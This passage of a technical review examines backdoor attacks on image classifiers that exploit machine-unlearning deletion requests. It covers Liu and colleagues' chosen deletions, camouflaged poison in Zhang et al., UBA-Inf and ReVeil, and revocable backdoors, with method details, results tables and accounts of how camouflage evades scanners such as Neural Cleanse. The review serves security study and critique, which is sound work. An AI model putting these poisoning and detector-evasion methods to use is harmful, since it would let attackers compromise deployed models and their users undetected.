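with $\tau$ the unlearning rate. Deleting record $j$ helps the attacker when this product is negative, which means that the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. Di and colleagues built their camouflage samples to have gradients of this kind, whereas this attacker looks for ordinary records that have them by accident. The weighting is a simplification. The formulas that Liu and colleagues published smooth only the count and still apply a hard cutoff at 0.5 in the update itself, which would leave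 the two loss terms with no useful gradient in $\omega_j$. Their code presumably uses something like this weighting.

They tested the attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with an original accuracy of 91.0 per cent. Besides the first-order and second-order methods, they used UnrollSGD, an approximate method that computes the deleted records' gradients at the initial parameters and adds them to the final parameters. The results are averages over five runs.

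| Attacker's share of the data | Unlearning method | Share deleted | ASR | BA | BA after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | First-order | 2.1% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 89.3% |
| 10% | Second-order | 2.7% | 64.7% | 88.8% | 89.6% |
| 10% | UnrollSGD | 2.2% | 58.1% | 89.1% | 89.8% |
| 50% | First-order | 4.1% | 92.3% | 78.9% | 85.2% |
| 50% | Second-order | 4.3% | 80.9% | 84.6% | 87.7% |
| 50% | UnrollSGD | 3.1% | 85.8% | 80.6% | 89.9% |

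On 100 classes of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the attack success rate ranged from 50.7 to 90.1 per cent, and accuracy fell from 62.4 per cent to between 52.3 and 60.8 per cent.

The attack often succeeded even when the attacker did not know exactly what the owner would do. ASR was still about 75 per cent when the attacker held 40 per cent of the data and other users supplied 60 per cent of the deleted records. When the attacker prepared for the wrong one of the three unlearning methods, ASR was 68 to 78 per cent, compared with 81 to 88 per cent for the right one.

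The attacker needs a lot of data, though. A tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, of which the attacker deleted about 1,050. Liu and colleagues didn't test shares below 10 per cent, so we don't know whether 5,000 records would be enough in a larger training set.

The loss of accuracy is also easy to notice. Liu and colleagues call a fall of less than 10 points acceptable, but with the first-order method and half the data, accuracy fell by 12.1 points and the error rate more than doubled. Deleting the same number of records at random lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, so about half of the fall came from the unlearning method rather than the attacker's choices. An owner used to such losses might not suspect an attack. The attacker could also accept a lower attack success rate in exchange for better accuracy, since Liu and colleagues weighted the loss on triggered images more than three times as heavily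 as the loss on clean ones.

### Separating the deletion from the trigger

The baseline in these experiments combined randomly chosen deletions with a random trigger, and its ASR never exceeded 2.2 per cent. This shows, as expected, that a random pattern does not fool the model. To tell how much the deletions contribute, we would need to know the optimised trigger's ASR on a model from which the owner has deleted nothing.

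Creating a backdoor by choosing what to delete might work quite well. Small, calculated changes to an image, called adversarial perturbations, can make a normally trained network misclassify it. Some of these perturbations are both universal, meaning that one pattern works on most images, and targeted, meaning that the network assigns those images to a class the attacker chose. Such a pattern works like a backdoor trigger, without any poisoning or deletion. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls these weaknesses "natural backdoors" and gives examples from networks trained on clean data.

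Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, made patterns like these for two unaltered CIFAR-10 networks. A pattern with 5 per cent of the magnitude of an average image made the networks classify more than 80 per cent of images as the chosen class. That figure includes images that already belonged to the class, and without them it would be at least 78 per cent. Liu and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 6. If they used the usual scale from 0 to 255, which they don't state, their trigger's magnitude was at most about 4.5 per cent of the same average. Hirano and Takemoto therefore did about as well without deleting anything as Liu and colleagues did after deleting 2.1 per cent of the training data.

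The comparison is rough because Hirano and Takemoto limited the total size of the pattern rather than the change to each pixel, and they attacked different networks. Their success rate also rose steeply between magnitudes of 2 and 6 per cent, so a difference of half a percentage point could matter. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reported success rates of 93 to 99 per cent for universal targeted perturbations on CIFAR-10 models, but such rates depend heavily on how large a change the attacker may make.

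There is some evidence that deletion also contributes. The pixel limit was the same for every row of the CIFAR-10 table, yet ASR under the first-order method rose from 72.3 to 92.3 per cent as the attacker's share of the data grew from 10 to 50 per cent. Owning more of the training data does not in itself make a trigger stronger, so the deletions must explain the increase. They may have moved the model in the direction the attacker wanted, or damaged it and made it easier to fool. A higher unlearning rate also raised ASR while lowering accuracy, which fits either explanation.

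To help check whether the choice of deletions creates the backdoor, one could optimise a trigger against the original model and another against the model after an equal number of random deletions. Nobody seems to have published either control experiment for this attack. In their own attack, Zhao and colleagues guarded against the possibility that the trigger works without the deletions by training it not to work on a clean model.

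Another doubt is that Liu and colleagues tested the attack without poisoning only on approximate unlearning methods, and it may not work if the owner retrains from scratch. After the smallest of these attacks on CIFAR-10, a retrained model would learn from about 48,950 genuine, correctly labelled images, and it is hard to see how leaving out 1,050 ordinary pictures could give it a backdoor. By contrast, the camouflaged attack by Di and colleagues works because retraining itself produces a poisoned model.

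An experiment can separate the two effects by using exact unlearning first. *UBA-ORL* (2026) does this for an attack on offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from recorded behaviour. Its main experiments use full retraining. In three further tests, an approximate method weakened the attack somewhat, to 69 to 91 per cent of the activation seen with retraining. That attack relies on planted poison, and approximation errors could account for most of the effect of an attack that plants nothing.

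### Strengthening a weak backdoor

In Liu and colleagues' other attack, the attacker plants a few poisoned images in advance. This is a clean-label backdoor, so the attacker adds the trigger only to images of the target class. The trigger is a fixed pattern hidden in the image's fine detail. With so few poisoned images, the model learns only a weak link between the pattern and the class. The attacker then chooses what to delete using the same objective as before, but keeps the trigger fixed.

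The results below are for CIFAR-10 and the first-order method.

| Poisoned share | Attacker's share of the data | ASR before deletion | ASR after chosen deletions | ASR after random deletions | BA after chosen deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 23.0% | 45.0% | 22.6% | 88.2% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 23.0% | 71.4% | 14.8% | 72.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 37.4% | 58.4% | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 37.4% | 86.3% | 26.7% | 79.4% |

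This is much better evidence that the choice of deletions matters. With the same trigger, chosen deletions strengthened the backdoor, while random deletions weakened it. The attacker fixed the trigger before training, so it cannot be a perturbation calculated from the finished model.

However, the backdoor was partly active before any deletion. With 1 per cent poison, the model assigned more than a third of triggered images to the attacker's class. Halving the poison lowered that figure to 23.0 per cent, but an attacker with a tenth of the data reached only 45.0 per cent after deletion. The attacker also has to alter a large part of its images from one class. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, which is every target-class image owned by an attacker whose 5,000 images are spread evenly over the ten classes.

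Liu and colleagues also tried this attack on SISA, their only test of an exact method. They split the data into five shards and raised the poisoned share to 3 per cent. The attacker knew the shard models and which shards held the planted data, and fine-tuned each of those models on that data to see which records affected the attack. Chosen deletions beat random ones whether the attacker targeted two, three or four shards. This shows that the attack does not depend entirely on approximation errors. However, the assumptions favour the attacker, since few outsiders would know how a company had split its data, and 3 per cent of CIFAR-10 is 30 per cent of the images in the target class.

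In the black-box tests, the attacker held 40 per cent of the data, knew the unlearning method, and trained a substitute model on the class probabilities that the owner's model returned. Across nine pairings of three architectures, ASR ranged from 22.3 to 64.8 per cent without poisoning and from 49.1 to 77.3 per cent with it. The lowest figure came from using a MobileNetV2 substitute to attack a ResNet-18. Poisoning probably helps because the owner's model learns the trigger during its own training, so only the choice of deletions has to transfer from the substitute, whereas without poisoning the trigger has to transfer too. Accuracy after these attacks was between 70.4 and 85.1 per cent.

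Finally, they ran two methods for finding poisoned training records, Anti-Backdoor Learning and Backdoor Defense via Unlearning. With 1 per cent poison and a 40 per cent data share, the attack still had a high ASR after either one. The attack without poisoning has no poisoned records for such methods to find, so the owner would have to examine the requests or the updated model to catch it.

Later papers have not tested these results independently. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* claims an improvement of more than 32 per cent in ASR over the attack with poisoning, but it had no official code for that attack and compared its results with published figures. For ResNet, it compares its own 83.3 per cent, achieved with 5 per cent poison, with 45.0 per cent, the result for an attacker with 0.5 per cent poison and a tenth of the data. For VGG, it cites 64.8 per cent, which appears in Liu and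 colleagues' tables only for a black-box run of the attack *without* poisoning. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

### The most damaging set of deletions

Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) asked in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* how much harm people can do by choosing what to delete. They measured lost accuracy rather than a backdoor. Their theory assumes that the owner always retrains from scratch, so the harm can't come from approximation errors in unlearning.

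They describe "requesters", the people who ask for deletions, by two properties. An adaptive requester sees the updated model after each deletion before choosing the next, while a nonadaptive one fixes the whole list in advance. A collective requester knows the entire training set, like a guild of novelists who agree to withdraw their books together. An individual requester judges each record without knowing what else is in the training set, like participants in a medical study who don't know one another. The attacker in Liu and colleagues' experiments sends a fixed list and knows only part of the training data, so it has less information than a collective requester.

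The theory uses a simple learning task. The population consists of several groups, each with its own label, and the training set contains some number of identical copies from each group. The best possible model memorises the label of every group in the training set and guesses on the rest, with a 50 per cent chance of being right. Deleting a group's copies therefore has no effect until the last one is removed, which raises the error rate by half of that group's share of the population.

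Suppose groups A, B and C make up 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the population and have 9, 5 and 4 copies in the training set. A requester can delete up to ten records. Deleting all nine copies of A lowers the model's accuracy by 20 percentage points, but deleting the nine copies of B and C combined lowers it by 30. Ten random deletions would lower it by about 1.4 points on average, because they rarely remove a whole group. Choosing the most damaging deletions is a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A group's weight is its number of copies, and its value is its share of the population.

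In the worst case, knowing the training set multiplies the requester's chance of success by at least 1.5. For example, two groups may be equally common, with a deletion budget equal to the expected size of each. In a large data set, each group is then small enough to delete with a probability of about 1/2. A collective requester can see the counts and pick the smaller group, so the attack fails only if both groups are too large, and it succeeds with a probability of about 3/4. An individual requester has to guess and succeeds with a probability of about 1/2.

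In an example that Cianfarani and Cohen found by a numerical search over three groups, seeing the intermediate models helps an individual requester by a factor of at least 1.06. It gives the best collective requester no advantage, because under full retraining the final model depends only on the complete set of deleted records, and someone who knows the training data can work out the best set in advance. The collective result holds for any learning task if the requester has unlimited computing power.

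For real images, finding the best set of records to delete is infeasible, so Cianfarani and Cohen approximated each record's Shapley value, which is the average amount the record adds to the model's accuracy across all possible subsets of the other records. Their requester deleted the records with the highest estimated values first. They tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which the requester deleted 9,000 (36 per cent).

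| Requester, with full retraining | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random deletions | 83.2% |
| Shapley values computed once | 81.6% |
| Shapley values recomputed as deletions proceed | 62.7% |

Deleting records by a single Shapley ranking harmed the model barely more than deleting them at random. One reason may be that Shapley values divide credit among similar records. In the simple task, suppose group A has one copy and a third of the population, and group B has two copies and the other two thirds. All three records then have the same Shapley value. If the requester may delete only one, removing the copy of A raises the error rate by a sixth, but removing a copy of B does not change it. Recomputing the values shows the requester when a record has become the last copy from its group.

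The theorem compares the best possible requesters, not these approximations, so the large gain from recomputing does not contradict it. A collective requester with enough computing power could simulate all the deletions beforehand and send the same damaging list at once. But the requester does need to know the training data. A version that computed Shapley values on a separate sample did less damage than random deletion, which Cianfarani and Cohen attribute to a noisy estimate.

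In these experiments, retraining after randomly deleting 36 per cent of the data lowered accuracy by a little over 4 points. Liu and colleagues reported a drop of 5.8 points after randomly deleting only 4.1 per cent and applying a first-order update. The training sets differed in size, but the network and the image collection were the same, so the update itself, rather than the missing data, probably caused most of the loss that Liu and colleagues saw.

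The results of Cianfarani and Cohen's experiments also depended on the unlearning method. Relabelling, which trains the model further with random labels on the forget set, gave roughly the same pattern as retraining. With SCRUB, which trains a new model to imitate the old one except on the forget set, there was little or no loss of accuracy, even when the requester recomputed the values. An approximate method can therefore protect the owner against one harmful choice of deletions, even if another makes a different attack possible.

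Neither study shows that deletion alone can create a backdoor under exact retraining. In the simple task, a requester can make the model fail on a chosen group by deleting every example of it, but the model then guesses instead of favouring a class the requester picked. The owner may also be able to repair the damage by collecting new examples to replace the deleted ones. Cianfarani and Cohen left such countermeasures out of their analysis and say it is unclear how hard it would be to offset the effect of chosen deletions.

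## Camouflaged backdoors against cloud training services

If the owner answers deletion requests by retraining from scratch, a backdoor attacker almost certainly has to leave poison in the training data. Di and colleagues showed how to hide poison aimed at a single image, but they needed gradients from a copy of the owner's network. Hiding a backdoor is harder in that the camouflage must stop the trigger from working on any image, including those the attacker has not yet chosen. However, the attacker designs the trigger and can put the same pattern on the camouflage samples, which makes the task easier.

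### Camouflage from a brighter trigger

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, built a simple attack of this kind. Their attacker knows nothing about the owner's model or anyone else's data, but can choose the labels of the planted images. The trigger is a small white square in the bottom right corner. The poison samples are pictures of many kinds with a faint version of the square, all labelled with the attacker's class. The camouflage samples carry a brighter version and keep their correct labels. Training on both sets teaches the model to ignore the square, and the researchers report that a brighter square on the camouflage samples suppresses the backdoor more effectively.

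The results below are averages over five runs in which the owner retrained from scratch. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing.

| Data set | Poison samples | Camouflage samples | ASR before deletion | ASR after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 150 | 4.8% | 93.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 100 | 1.9% | 89.0% |
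| GTSRB | 300 | 600 | 5.1% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 100 | 0.5% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary images was on average only 0.15 percentage points below that of a clean model.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked single images, as Di and colleagues had done. They made noisy copies of one picture, gave five of them the wrong label and 10 or 15 the right one, and later had the correctly labelled copies deleted. The deletion raised ASR on the picture and 50 further noisy copies from 0 to 100 per cent on all four data sets. The attack in *Hidden Poison* needed about 300 poison images and was less reliable, but all its labels were correct. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker uploads near-copies of the target picture under two different labels, so an owner could find them by looking for near-duplicates with different labels.

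Splitting the data into shards meant the attacker needed more samples to plant the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the attack took 300 poison and 100 camouflage samples against a single model, but 1,500 and 1,000 against SISA with nine shards. Sharding also reduced accuracy from 87.2 to 78.4 per cent. Dividing each shard into slices had little effect on the attack.

### Services that can retrain and services that cannot

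Zhang and colleagues considered only full retraining and SISA, but Huang and colleagues designed their attack, UBA-Inf, for a wider range of cloud services. In this setting, sometimes called unlearning-as-a-service, a company hosts a model and lets its users add training data and later have that data's influence removed, so any user can be the attacker.

They classify these services by whether a service trains its model once or keeps updating it as users upload more data, and by whether it has full or restricted access to the original training data when a deletion request arrives. A service with restricted access has to work mainly with the records it is asked to delete. The level of access largely determines which unlearning methods are possible.

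| Method | How it removes records | Needs the original training data? | Where Huang and colleagues consider it usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | trains again without them | yes | full access |
| SISA | retrains the affected shards | yes | full access |
| PUMA | estimates their influence and reweights other records to protect accuracy | yes | full access |
| GBU | moves the parameters away from the records and towards altered copies of them | no | full access, restricted access, continual training |
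| LIRF | trains further on the records with random labels | no | continual training |

GBU is their name for the gradient-based method of Warnecke and colleagues. If $\tilde z$ is an altered copy of a deleted record $z$, its first-order version computes

$$\theta'=\theta+\tau\Big(\sum_{z\in F}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\theta)-\sum_{z\in F}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\tilde z,\theta)\Big).$$

The attacker's options also depend on how often the service trains its model. If it trains only once, the attacker has to upload all the planted records together and can make only a limited number of deletion requests. A service that trains continually allows more uploads and more deletion requests. The attacker can also query the model with triggered images from time to time and request the deletion when the backdoor starts to fade.

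### Choosing the pixels with influence functions

UBA-Inf uses existing methods to make the poison samples and adds its own method for the camouflage. The attacker makes the camouflage samples by adding the trigger to pictures from classes other than the target class and keeping the correct labels, much as Zhang and colleagues do. The attacker then makes small changes to the pixels so that training on these pictures weakens the backdoor as much as possible.

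An influence function estimates which changes will do this. Let $z=(x,y)$ be a camouflage sample, $z'$ a poison sample, $n$ the number of training records and $H$ the Hessian of the average training loss. A small pixel change $\delta$ alters the gradient of $z$ by about $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\theta)\,\delta$. If the model were retrained with the altered picture, its best parameters would shift by about

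$$-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\theta)\,\delta.$$

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on $z'$ gives the resulting change in that loss, which is $\frac{1}{n}I(z,z')\,\delta$ with

$$I(z,z')=-\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z',\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

The label of $z'$ is the attacker's class, so a high loss means that the model does not put this triggered picture in that class, which is what the attacker wants before the deletion. The attacker therefore averages $I$ over the poison samples and moves each pixel of the camouflage slightly in the direction that raises the poison samples' loss. Apart from the trigger, no pixel value changes by more than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255.

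Gradient matching, which Di and colleagues used, compares the directions of two training steps. The influence function instead estimates where training will end up. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may fail for deep networks. They use the estimate only to find a useful direction for the pixel changes, and repeat the calculation after retuning the model on the latest camouflage.

All of this happens on a surrogate, a publicly available network pretrained on ImageNet. Only its last layers were tuned, using a tenth of the victim's training set as the attacker's own data. A real attacker would have to find similar data elsewhere, so the test favours the attacker. The choice of surrogate network mattered less. Across nine pairings of three surrogates and three victim networks, ASR was between 16 and 28 per cent before the deletion and between 75 and 90 per cent after unlearning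 with PUMA.

It is hard to tell how much the influence calculation contributes, because triggered pictures with correct labels already work as camouflage without it. The closest comparison is with the researchers' own reproduction of the attack by Zhang and colleagues. With equal numbers of planted samples on CIFAR-10, ASR before the deletion was 36.7 per cent for the reproduction and 21.9 per cent for UBA-Inf. After unlearning with PUMA, the figures were 50.1 and 80.4 per cent. Full retraining raised both to 100 per cent.

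But the reproduction seems much weaker than the original. On MNIST, its ASR was 90.1 per cent before any deletion, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported 4.8 per cent with fewer planted samples. One possible reason is that the original attack needs a camouflage trigger brighter than the poison trigger, which is impossible if the poison already carries the square at full strength.

### Results before and after the deletion

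The main UBA-Inf experiment used CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network and BadNets, a standard backdoor that puts a small patch on each picture and gives it the attacker's label. The paper states in one place that the attacker planted 400 backdoor samples and 200 camouflage samples, but its appendix gives 600 and 200, or 1.2 and 0.4 per cent of the training set. The appendix must be right about this experiment, because the experiment's ASR of 21.94 per cent matches the entry for 600 and 200 in a grid of results, where the entry for 400 and 200 is 17.80 per cent.

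| Unlearning method | ASR before | ASR after | BA before | BA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 21.94% | 100.00% | 93.26% | 93.48% |
| SISA, 3 shards | 12.26% | 99.98% | 90.76% | 90.65% |
| SISA, 5 shards | 17.01% | 99.94% | 88.74% | 88.68% |
| PUMA | 21.94% | 80.44% | 93.26% | 89.50% |
| GBU | 21.94% | 83.60% | 93.26% | 90.53% |

For SISA, the attacker planted more samples, 600 and 300 with three shards and 1,000 and 500 with five. Exact unlearning activated the backdoor almost perfectly and left accuracy unchanged. The attack also worked with approximate methods, as Di and colleagues had expected, but about a fifth of triggered images were not classified as the attacker's class, and accuracy fell by around 3 points.

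The attack worked less consistently with other triggers. Huang and colleagues also tried Blended, which overlays a faint image on the whole picture, and two clean-label methods, LC and Sig. LC combines a patch with small changes that make the original object harder to recognise, and Sig adds faint stripes. With full retraining on CIFAR-10, all three reached an ASR between 89 and 92 per cent after the deletion. However, LC's ASR rose only from 0.02 to 5.15 per cent on GTSRB and from 2.15 to 28.11 per cent on TinyImageNet. Sig reached 34.66 per cent on MNIST when the owner used SISA with five shards.

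In these failures, the low ASR before the deletion does not show that the camouflage worked, because there was hardly any backdoor to hide. Huang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to limitations of the triggers and suggest that the attacker choose another trigger. That may be difficult for an attacker who cannot set the labels, since the two triggers that failed are the clean-label ones. LC also needs many backdoor samples. On CIFAR-10 it took 3,000, equal to 60 per cent of the original images in the target class, even though the paper's introduction describes poisoning 2 per cent of the training data.

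The attacker also needs the owner to grant nearly the whole request. The following ASR figures are for models fully retrained on CIFAR-10 after the owner deleted only part of the camouflage.

| Camouflage deleted | Zhang and colleagues | UBA-Inf |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5% | 21.9% |
| 50% | 5.2% | 32.8% |
| 80% | 40.2% | 70.6% |
| 90% | 57.9% | 86.9% |
| all | 77.7% | 100.0% |

An owner who refuses half of the deletion requests would keep the backdoor mostly suppressed, even without knowing which records are malicious. But that owner would also be refusing people who may have a right to deletion.

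Approximate methods behaved less predictably when the owner divided the request into batches. Huang and colleagues used GBU to delete the 200 camouflage samples in four groups of 50. ASR rose from 21.9 to 51.5 per cent after the first group, fell to 17.2 per cent after the second, and ended at 77.0 per cent after the fourth. An attacker would find such a backdoor hard to control until the last group was deleted.

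Large batches gave the owner some protection. When the provider batched 5,000 deletions, 200 of them camouflage samples and the rest ordinary records, ASR after GBU was only 19.7 per cent. Accuracy also fell to 84.5 per cent, so much of the protection may come from general damage to the model. PUMA still gave an ASR of 67.1 per cent with a batch of that size. Under full retraining, the other records in the batch make no difference as long as all the camouflage samples are deleted.

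### How dormant is the hidden backdoor?

Before the deletion, the ASR is 22 per cent, meaning the model already assigns that share of triggered images to the attacker's class. A clean model with 93 per cent accuracy would do so for under 1 per cent of images on average, because its errors are spread over nine wrong classes. The camouflage has weakened the backdoor considerably, but calling it "dormant" is an overstatement.

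This matters most if the attacker can try several images. Suppose an attacker needs to get any one of five triggered images past a filter, and each succeeds independently with a probability of 0.22. Without any deletion, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.78^5$, or about 71 per cent. For this attacker, unlearning only makes a usable backdoor more reliable. Unlearning is much more valuable to someone who has one chance with one image.

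The attacker can hide the backdoor better by planting more camouflage samples. With 600 backdoor samples, raising the number of camouflage samples from 200 to 1,000 lowered ASR from 21.9 to 6.9 per cent, but the attacker then has to upload more images and request five times as many deletions. The lowest ASR in the grid was 2.3 per cent, with 200 backdoor and 1,000 camouflage samples.

An owner can't measure ASR without knowing the trigger, so whether a scanner can find the trigger matters more in practice. Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner, looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign pictures to a given class. A class that needs an unusually small pattern probably has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse measures how unusual the pattern's size is with an anomaly index, and the usual threshold is a magnitude of 2. Huang and colleagues also used Pixel-Backdoor, which reconstructs triggers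 in a similar way, and AEVA, which needs only the model's outputs. They scanned models for four data sets before the deletion.

| Scanner | Backdoors found without camouflage | Found in the reproduction of Zhang and colleagues | Found in UBA-Inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pixel-Backdoor | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| AEVA | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The paper claims that all three scanners detected the backdoor without camouflage, but three of those twelve results do not reach the threshold of 2. AEVA missed half of the ordinary backdoors, so its failure to find UBA-Inf is weak evidence. The results for Neural Cleanse are much more convincing. Across 25 combinations of backdoor and camouflage sample counts, Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in only two, both with 1,000 backdoor samples and at most 400 camouflage samples.

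Zhang and colleagues had already obtained similar results for their attack. The average Neural Cleanse index was 1.06, well below the threshold. A second scanner, Randomized Channel Shuffling, compares how models react when parts of the network are rearranged. It scored 0.469 at separating camouflaged models from clean ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But in the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse detected the attack, probably because the backdoor was much less well hidden.

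The scanners fail because they look for a strong link between a small pattern and a class, and the camouflage weakens that link. Once the deletion restores the link, they can detect the patch trigger again. Zhang and colleagues also propose two ways of recognising the deletion requests. Huang and colleagues tested these on UBA-Inf, with mixed results.

Repairing the model before the deletion doesn't solve the problem either. Huang and colleagues trained the camouflaged CIFAR-10 model further to try to remove any backdoor, which lowered ASR from 21.9 to 8.2 per cent. After the owner then deleted the camouflage with PUMA, ASR was 80.4 per cent, the same as without the repair. If the owner deletes the camouflage by full retraining, the repair has no effect, because the owner discards the repaired parameters and trains again on data that still contains the poison.

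### A backdoor that fades and returns

A model that keeps learning from new data tends to lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This forgetting also weakens backdoors, but Huang and colleagues argue that an attacker can use unlearning to restore them.

They trained a model on clean data for 200 epochs, or passes through the current data. Over the next 40 epochs, an ordinary BadNets attacker added 400 backdoor samples. The UBA-Inf attacker added the same number, plus 200 camouflage samples in the first 20 of those epochs. After that, both models received only clean data. The figures of 400 and 200 that the paper mistakenly gives for its main experiment may come from this one.

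The ordinary backdoor's ASR fell below 50 per cent in about 20 epochs. UBA-Inf faded in much the same way, but when the attacker had the camouflage deleted, its ASR jumped to a new peak. It then stayed at around 70 to 80 per cent for some time and took 80 epochs to fall below 50 per cent. The claim of a fourfold improvement in persistence rests on this difference. *UBA-ORL* later describes it as a fourfold improvement in ASR, which Huang and colleagues do not claim.

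The UBA-Inf backdoor in this experiment was active until shortly before the deletion, with an ASR above 50 per cent, probably because the attacker had kept adding backdoor samples after the camouflage stopped. The evidence for persistence and concealment therefore comes from different set-ups, and we don't know whether one attack can achieve both.

It is also unclear whether deletion is the best way to revive a fading backdoor. In a service that trains continually, the attacker could instead upload another 400 backdoor samples. The experiment compares an attacker who acts again with one who does nothing after the initial upload, so some advantage for the first is unsurprising. A deletion might still attract less attention than a new upload of mislabelled pictures.

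### Camouflage without a surrogate

*ReVeil* requires neither a surrogate model nor the data to train one. The attacker takes pictures containing the trigger, adds a little random noise, restores their correct labels and submits them with the poisoned pictures. The paper gives Clearview AI as an example of a suitable target. Clearview sells face recognition to police forces and trains its models on pictures collected from the web. An outsider may influence those pictures but cannot query the model or obtain a copy.

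The experiments used four kinds of trigger on four data sets, with five camouflage samples for every poison sample. The results are averages over the four triggers.

| Data set | ASR with poison only | ASR with camouflage | ASR after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.06% | 17.89% | 99.31% |
| GTSRB | 97.56% | 6.62% | 96.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.65% | 9.24% | 93.75% |
| TinyImageNet | 95.96% | 11.57% | 95.23% |

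On average, accuracy was less than 1.5 percentage points lower than with poison alone. The owner used a simple form of SISA, so the results concern exact unlearning. *ReVeil* states that approximate methods should also work but does not test them.

The noise probably matters very little. On the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale, the chosen noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one step in an ordinary image file. Rounding to whole steps would erase it from about 95 per cent of the pixel values. For the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, ASR with camouflage was 17.7 per cent at this level and only 20.6 per cent with a hundredth as much noise. Much stronger noise made the camouflage worse. The correct labels on triggered pictures seem to produce nearly all of the camouflage effect, although a test with no noise would be needed to confirm this.

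Without a surrogate, the attacker has to plant far more images. With equal numbers of poison and camouflage samples, the attack success rate for BadNets on CIFAR-10 was still 63.4 per cent. With five camouflage samples for each poison sample, the attacker adds 500 poison and 2,500 camouflage samples to the 50,000 clean images. For WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the picture, the attacker adds 5,000 and 25,000. Planted images would then make up more than a third of the training set, and few outsiders could supply that many or have 25,000 deleted without being noticed.

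By comparison, UBA-Inf had an ASR of 21.9 per cent before the deletion with one camouflage sample for every three poison samples. This suggests that its pixel changes help, though the patches and networks differ. Zhang and colleagues' brighter square gave a lower ASR at the same ratio and needed no surrogate, but their backdoor was weaker after the deletion.

*ReVeil* also reports tests with the detectors Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Beatrix. STRIP mixes an input with other pictures and checks whether the prediction is suspiciously stable, while Beatrix checks the network's internal activity for unusual patterns. With the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, all three found the backdoor when there were equal numbers of poison and camouflage samples, but none did when there was five times as much camouflage. Some of the margins were small. The Neural Cleanse index was 2.12, barely above the threshold,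 when ASR was 63.4 per cent, and the Beatrix index was 7.01, against a threshold of 7.38, with four camouflage samples per poison sample.

### Switching the backdoor off again

A backdoor that remains in the model after the attack can still be found later. To avoid this, *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order of events. Its "revocable" backdoor is active as soon as training ends. After using the backdoor, the attacker asks the owner to delete some of the poison, and the model stops responding to the trigger.

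In this attack, the attacker adds a faint pattern to correctly labelled pictures of the target class and uses no camouflage samples. A small network, the trigger generator, produces the pattern for each picture. To train it, the attacker repeatedly simulates both the poisoning and the later unlearning on a surrogate model. The trigger must be faint, work on the poisoned model and fail on the unlearned one. It must also have no effect on a clean model, since otherwise it would just be an adversarial perturbation.

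The first two aims conflict, since a stronger backdoor is harder to remove. Song and colleagues reduced the conflict by always using the same poison pictures and by adjusting the gradient for one aim when it opposed the gradient for the other. Without these measures, ASR after the deletion was 68.6 per cent instead of 25.1 per cent.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned 5 per cent of the training set, or 2,500 images, and later had 250 of them deleted. The attacker prepared the trigger for one of two approximate unlearning methods, and the owner used either that method or the other.

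| Method the attacker prepared for | Method the owner used | ASR before | ASR after | BA before | BA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | First-order | 98.4% | 25.1% | 94.3% | 90.1% |
| First-order | UnrollSGD | 98.4% | 4.4% | 94.3% | 82.9% |
| UnrollSGD | First-order | 97.3% | 12.9% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| UnrollSGD | UnrollSGD | 97.3% | 0.1% | 94.2% | 83.3% |

Only UnrollSGD removed the backdoor almost completely, but it also lowered accuracy by about 11 points. A drop that large after deleting 250 of 50,000 images would give the owner good reason to investigate.

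Most of the effect also seems to come from the unlearning method. When the generator did not account for the unlearning step, a first-order update still lowered ASR from 97.5 to 32.5 per cent. Under the same conditions, ASR fell from 98.5 to 46.0 per cent for COMBAT, an existing clean-label backdoor that was not designed to be removed. A first-order update raises the loss on the deleted images, all of which link the trigger to the target class. It can therefore weaken that link throughout the model, even though nine tenths of the poison remains in the training data.

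Exact retraining would probably not remove the backdoor. After the deletion, the training set would still contain 2,250 poison images, or about 4.5 per cent of the data. In the researchers' tests, ASR before any unlearning was 89.9 per cent with 3 per cent poison and 69.7 per cent with 0.5 per cent, so a retrained model should have an ASR well above 89 per cent. To remove the backdoor under exact unlearning, the attacker would have to request the deletion of nearly all 2,500 poison images, a number equal to half the target class. By contrast, exact retraining is the most reliable way to activate a camouflaged attack.

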